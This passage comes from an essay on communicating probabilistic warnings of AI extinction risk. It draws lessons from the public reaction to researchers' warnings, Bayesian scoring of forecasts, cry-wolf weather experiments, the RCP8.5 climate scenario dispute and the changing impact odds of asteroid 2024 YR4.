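Others complained that the warnings gave people nothing to do. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) describes a friend who asked what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse" and found no answer in Coxon's post. Forlini wanted documents and examples of wrongdoing. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that it would lead to terrible policy.

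This is partly unfair. In his thread, Coxon did mention agreements between American companies to slow down, and he said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models. But he appealed directly only to other researchers, so Forlini's friend had good reason to feel that the thread wasn't meant for her. By November he was more specific, saying that Anthropic should refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement and that only political action would slow the companies down.

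Hubinger's number didn't help with this problem either. If he had said how much a slowdown would reduce the 10%, readers would at least have known whether he thought one was worth demanding.

### Why this warning spread

The reaction is hard to credit to the number, because Coxon's post, which didn't give one, spread much further than Hubinger's. Forlini reports more than 150 million views for Coxon's post by 10 September, and IBTimes Australia reports more than 10 million for Hubinger's. Hinton had also been giving odds of 10% to 20% for years without causing a comparable reaction.

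Resignations over safety weren't new. Lichtenberg notes that when Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views, and that Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. By September the public had heard about the Hugging Face attack and was increasingly hostile to new data centres. Coxon had also given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive story, and on the same day Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast, according to Interconnects. Any of these could have made the difference, and there is no comparable case without them to check against.

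The episode does show that a moderate number can be alarming in its own right. Many listeners found the number the most shocking part, and campaigners who keep quiet about their 10% because it might reassure people should take this seriously. The reaction was partly due to the number coming from someone the company still employed to prevent the outcome, so Ruth might get a much quieter response.

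It also shows that people can be accused of concealing their views by understating the danger. Coxon alleged that people inside the companies sound calmer in public than in private, and Marks's remark about senior employees fits this. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Their complaint was that the public had heard too little about the danger, though these are the impressions of a few people who chose to speak, and none of them published a survey of their colleagues.

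Nobody asked readers how likely they thought Hubinger considered extinction, so that is still unknown. Derbyshire was horrified by a number she had repeated correctly, while Newport wrote as if disaster were likely. Millions of other people may have reacted like either of them. The view count doesn't show how many understood the 10% and found it intolerable, and how many saw "AI could kill all humans" and thought Hubinger expected it to happen.

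## What worst-case warnings do to credibility over time

Hubinger's ten-year window ends in September 2036. If humanity survives until then, some people will say he was wrong, even though a 10% chance of extinction leaves a 90% chance of survival. Campaigners have to care about this because they may need people to believe another warning later. How much credibility they lose depends heavily on the probability people thought they heard.

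### Scoring a 10% forecast

Suppose Ruth gives a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 and a sceptic gives 0.1%. Humanity survives. Ruth had given survival a 90% chance and the sceptic had given it 99.9%, so by Bayes' rule Sam should multiply the odds in Ruth's favour by:

0.90 / 0.999 ≈ 0.90

If Sam had thought Ruth and the sceptic equally likely to be right about the risk, he should now give Ruth a 47% chance of being right instead of 50%. A forecaster who had said 90% would lose much more credibility, because survival multiplies her odds of being right by 0.10 / 0.999, or about 0.10.

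Sam can only score the forecast he thinks Ruth made:

| Chance of extinction Sam thinks Ruth gave | Her odds against the sceptic are multiplied by | Sam's confidence in her falls from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 47% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 33% |
| 64% | 0.36 | 26% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 9% |

Sam inferred the 64% earlier from Ruth's headline. If he never learns her real number, he will lose about half his confidence in her over a forecast she didn't make. Her actual 10% forecasts would damage her credibility as much as one 90% forecast only if she made a new one every decade for about 220 years and humanity survived each time.

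Extinction would multiply Ruth's odds by 100 (0.10 / 0.001), but Sam would be dead and unable to update them. Ruth can therefore lose credibility from this forecast but never gain any. Some philosophers doubt that survival counts as evidence, since nobody can observe their own extinction. If they are right, even the 90% forecaster should lose no credibility, though few voters would accept this argument from someone who had predicted their almost certain death.

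Ruth can gain credibility from the two forecasts behind the 10%, which were a 40% chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2036 and a 25% chance that it then kills everyone. Anyone can check in 2036 whether superintelligence exists. If it doesn't, the 25% is still untested, and survival is no evidence about it either way. On Ruth's own numbers, this is the case in two thirds of the futures in which people survive (60% out of 90%).

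Someone who warns of extinction without giving a date can never be proved wrong, but readers may supply a date themselves. Coxon's warning about the end of the decade gave no probability, so humanity's survival wouldn't refute it either, but in January 2031 many people will probably still count it as a failed prediction.

### False alarms in the laboratory

Weather forecasters have the same problem more often, since they regularly warn of storms that don't arrive. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes an experiment in which University of Washington students managed a town's roads for 60 imaginary winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 of pretend money on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

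A computer advised most of the students when to salt. In some groups it recommended salt at a 10% chance of freezing, which produced many false alarms, and in others it waited for a higher chance. Half of the advised groups also saw the probability. The students rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 6:

| Chance of freezing at which the computer recommended salt | Share of recommendations that were false alarms | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
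|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.57 | 2.94 |

In a study of weather decisions, trust was lower where there were more false alarms. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* says the effect was moderate and quotes the researchers' claim that this was the first controlled evidence of a "cry wolf effect" in such decisions.

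Seeing the probability raised students' average trust from 2.49 to 2.74, but it made little difference in the group with the most false alarms. Between the lowest and highest false-alarm rates, trust fell by 0.56 points among students who saw the probability and 0.28 among those who didn't. The difference between those declines could easily be chance, but it isn't evidence that giving a probability reduces the trust a forecaster loses through false alarms.

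The experiment suggests that stating the probability works better than warning slightly less often. Raising the warning threshold from a 20% to a 30% chance of freezing didn't significantly increase the students' trust in the computer or improve their decisions. Adding the probability improved their decisions and made them more likely to follow the advice. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), the published version, reports the same result. Raising the threshold to 40% made the students less likely to follow the advice, perhaps because so many freezing nights then came without a warning.

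Another of LeClerc's experiments may be less welcome to campaigners. On one night, 286 students faced a chance of extreme cold that ranged from 10% to 31%, depending on their group. Protecting the roads was worthwhile at 17% or more. Only 19% of the students who saw the probability paid for protection, compared with 55% of those who saw just the forecast temperature. Even at 31%, fewer than a third of those who saw the probability paid.

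A third group of students read how much greater the odds of extreme cold were than on a typical winter night, for example "13.5 times greater". Of this group, 70% paid for protection, but 41% paid even when the chance was 10%, too low for protection to be worth the money. Ruth can't use this format because nobody knows the odds of AI causing extinction in a typical decade.

So giving people a probability can calm them too much, although 10% plainly didn't calm Victoria Derbyshire. That may be because a 10% chance of everyone dying sounds extremely high, even though a 31% chance of a cold night sounds low.

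These students also saw the weather after each of their 60 decisions, so they could learn how far to trust the computer. People can't learn how far to trust extinction warnings that way. The freezing probabilities also came from real weather forecasts with a long record, while Ruth's 10% is a personal judgement. And people may stop listening more slowly outside the laboratory. LeClerc cites a hurricane study that found most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would do so again.

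### Apocalypses that didn't happen

David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University collected 79 warnings closer in scale to Ruth's, all predicting climate-related apocalypse. The oldest dated from around the first Earth Day in 1970, and 48 had passed their predicted dates by the end of 2020. In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), they point out that people can only observe such forecasts failing.

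This record counts against the forecasters as a group. If each of the 48 catastrophes had independently had a 10% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding them all would have been about 0.6% (0.9<sup>48</sup>). Many of the predictions overlapped, so the true figure would be higher. The record doesn't show that warnings of catastrophe are always wrong, though, because nobody would have compiled the list if one of the worst had come true.

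Warnings of AI extinction overlap because they forecast the same event. If 48 campaigners each give a 10% chance of extinction by 2036, their shared estimate still leaves a 90% chance that it won't happen. A journalist who lists their forecasts in 2036 as 48 failed predictions will have counted one piece of weak evidence 48 times. The list would be stronger evidence if campaigners kept issuing the same forecast with later dates.

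Rode and Fischbeck also found that apocalyptic forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty much more often than other forecasters, so the most visible predictions tended to come from people with less expertise. A campaigner who says the chance of extinction is 10% might therefore lose readers to one who says that everyone will die, and then share the embarrassment when the other's predicted date passes.

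They advise climate scientists to make smaller, shorter-term predictions so that people can see whether the scientists are good at predicting. AI forecasters can do this too, as *AI 2027* does by giving a date for a superhuman coder. But these smaller predictions test only some of the beliefs behind a prediction of extinction.

### How a worst case became "business as usual"

In climate science, too, people have mistaken an unlikely outcome for the expected one. About 15 years ago, researchers settled on four standard pathways for greenhouse gases so that climate models could start from the same assumptions. The highest, Representative Concentration Pathway 8.5 (RCP8.5), is named for its extra heating by 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre.

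RCP8.5's creators meant it as a high-emissions scenario, but Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) notes that scientists and popular writers widely described it as "business as usual". It is only one of many possible futures without new climate policy, and one with enormous coal use. The mistake is understandable, because a world without new policy sounds like the one people already live in.

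In *Emissions*, published in the journal Nature in January 2020, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and the policy researcher Glen Peters told their colleagues to "stop using the worst-case scenario for climate warming as the most likely outcome". They also worried that unreasonable scenarios could make targets such as those in the Paris Agreement seem less achievable than they are, according to E&E News' *Worst climate scenario probably won’t happen, scientists say*. An exaggerated AI warning could do similar harm, since someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely may decide there is no point trying to prevent it.

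Other climate scientists disagreed about how much this mattered. Gavin Schmidt of NASA was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual", but in *BAU wow wow* (2020) he called the change "not very substantive". Mann (2020) was more critical in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, noting that Hausfather had earlier put warming under business as usual at about 3°C, when the range usually cited from official projections was 3°C to 5°C.

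A third group defended the pathway itself. They had argued that it closely tracked total global carbon dioxide emissions until then, and Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, insisted that it was "neither problematic nor misleading". Critics answered that more moderate scenarios matched near-term emissions better by the same method. A pathway can also match past emissions and still be a poor guide to 2100, by which time most of this one's extra coal would have been burned.

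In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues wrote that the possibility of climate change causing worldwide collapse or even human extinction was "a dangerously underexplored topic". They thought sensible risk management had to include the worst cases. Matthew Burgess, Justin Ritchie and Roger Pielke Jr. replied in the same journal. In *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, Pielke explains their view that research and official assessments already emphasise extreme scenarios and that some people want even more of them.

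Both sides could be partly right. Scientists may have written too many papers that treat RCP8.5 as the expected future and too few about what would happen if civilisation began to break down. Hausfather and Peters objected to calling the worst outcomes likely, and Kemp and colleagues can argue for studying those outcomes without doing so.

Researchers can also study extremes without using RCP8.5. A study in Nature in March 2026 examined worst cases at 2°C of warming, far less than RCP8.5 would bring. This is a better way to report extreme outcomes, because readers learn how bad things could get in a future many of them already consider realistic. Ruth could similarly describe what might go wrong if governments regulate AI fairly well, instead of always assuming they do nothing.

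The comparison with AI fails in one important respect, because AI researchers have no agreed model that turns facts about computers, companies and laws into a probability of extinction. Climate scientists disagree about RCP8.5, but they can compare its coal use with estimates of the coal in the ground and its emissions with actual emissions, and they share models for working out how much warming follows. If somebody accuses Ruth of presenting a worst case as likely, she can prove that she said 10%, but neither can show that 10% is about right.

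### The executive order

Five years later, in May 2025, President Trump took up the dispute in an executive order on "gold standard science", which set rules for how US agencies use research. The order (Federal Register, 2025) describes RCP8.5 as a worst case based on "highly unlikely assumptions" and adds that scientists have warned against presenting it as a likely outcome. It also cites a court ruling against an agency whose focus on the worst case had threatened Maine's lobster fishery.

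That is a fair description of what Hausfather and Peters had said. The White House's press summary, *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025), went further. It claims that agencies relied on the scenario to justify policies that "hamper the American energy industry", and that scientists had criticised the scenario as misleading. Hausfather and Peters had criticised how people used the scenario, but a reader of the summary could easily think they had called the scenario itself dishonest.

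Even Pielke, one of RCP8.5's fiercest critics, wrote in *What is a "Worst Case" Climate Scenario?* that the order's own account of the scenario fell short of the gold standard, perhaps well short.

Under a presidential order described in PolicyRisk's *President Orders Science Back to the Gold Standard Era*, agencies must be open about how likely their scenarios are. They should rely on highly unlikely assumptions only when the law requires it or when the assumptions are relevant to the agency's work. Much of this is good advice on its own, but The Daily Climate's *Trump moves to rewrite the rules of science* reports that the order also lets political appointees "correct" scientific findings, and that more than 6,000 scientists, academics and physicians signed a letter of protest. A rule against presenting worst cases as likely can be used to stop people from studying them at all.

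Campaigners have used the same example. *The downgrading of the climate apocalypse*, from Net Zero Watch, a British group that opposes current climate policies, says reliance on RCP8.5 "made the worst case look like the expected case".

Careless use of RCP8.5 doesn't fully explain the order, since the administration was already hostile to climate policy and would probably have found another example. But this one was unusually useful to it because respected climate scientists had already documented the problem. The critics hardly needed to quote anyone selectively, as Schneider's opponents had to do to make him look dishonest.

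Somebody who opposes AI regulation could do the same to Ruth by showing her headline beside the 10% from an old interview and saying that campaigners present an unlikely disaster as the expected one. If the headline had included the 10%, he would have to argue that the number was too high, which is what people should be debating.

A rule like the one in the order would also be much harder to apply to AI. An official can point to coal reserves to justify calling RCP8.5's coal use highly unlikely. But experts disagree so much about how likely extinction is that the official's judgment would depend on which experts they chose to believe.

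### An asteroid with changing odds

Astronomers have shown that it is possible to publish an alarming probability, revise it repeatedly and then announce that the danger has gone. On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. It was about 60 metres across, big enough to devastate a city. BBC Sky at Night Magazine lists the odds that the American and European space agencies published as new observations came in:

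| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting Earth |
|---|---|
| 29 January | 1.2% |
| 7 February | 2.3% |
| 17 February | 2.6% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.005% |

The European Space Agency's own estimate of the risk that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 2.8% and had fallen to 0.001% by 25 February, according to its *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025).

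Astronomers expect the estimated chance of a hit to rise before it falls, even when an asteroid is going to miss, although the pattern looks like bad news followed by a lucky escape. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions on the day form a line a million kilometres long, all equally likely, and Earth covers 10,000 kilometres of it. The chance of a hit is 1%. Better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres with Earth still on it, and the chance rises to 2.5%. Further observations shorten the line until Earth is no longer on it, and the chance drops to zero.

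On 4 February, two weeks before the asteroid's impact probability peaked, analysts told a meeting of the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which coordinates such alerts, that it could pass 20% in the worst case but would probably fall below 0.1% (IAWN, 2025). At the peak, ESA again told the public that the rise was "an expected result" (ESA, 2025). Anyone who had read these statements had less reason to think that the experts kept changing their minds.

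*Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, calls the episode "generally a public relations success" because the agencies shared accurate information openly. Reporters often asked why the probability kept changing, and one newspaper redrew a map of possible impact sites to include extra countries, but most coverage was accurate. However, the verdict is in-house, and the review didn't measure whether the public trusted astronomers more or less afterwards.

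The agencies also didn't disclose everything. Deflecting the asteroid in under eight years would have been very difficult. Patrick Michel, who leads a European mission on asteroid deflection, says in Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses* that "we didn't really say" this to the public because they were fairly sure the risk would go away. They were right, but if the probability had stayed at 3%, people might have felt misled about how much anyone could do, even though every published number was correct.

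AI forecasters can't reproduce most of this. Three separate systems calculated the asteroid's first impact probability, and their answers were within 20% of one another, while estimates of the probability of extinction by AI can differ by a factor of thousands. Each change in the asteroid's odds came from new measurements of its position, whereas Ruth might move from 10% to 6% after reading a persuasive essay. Astronomers also get plenty of practice, since two or three newly found asteroids a year reach the first level of their public danger scale, and nearly all soon drop off it.

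The asteroid also had a known date, and its path didn't depend on what anyone said about it. A warning about AI may change what companies and governments do, so if people survive, nobody will know for certain whether the warning was wrong or whether it worked. The astronomers had no role in creating the danger they warned about, so they didn't face the suspicion of marketing that Hubinger did.

Ruth can still copy the way astronomers prepared people for the result. She might write:

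> By my own estimate, we will most likely all be alive in 2036. If nobody has built superintelligence by then, our survival will be almost no evidence about whether it is dangerous. If somebody has built it and we're fine, that will be evidence against my view, and I'll lower my 25% estimate.
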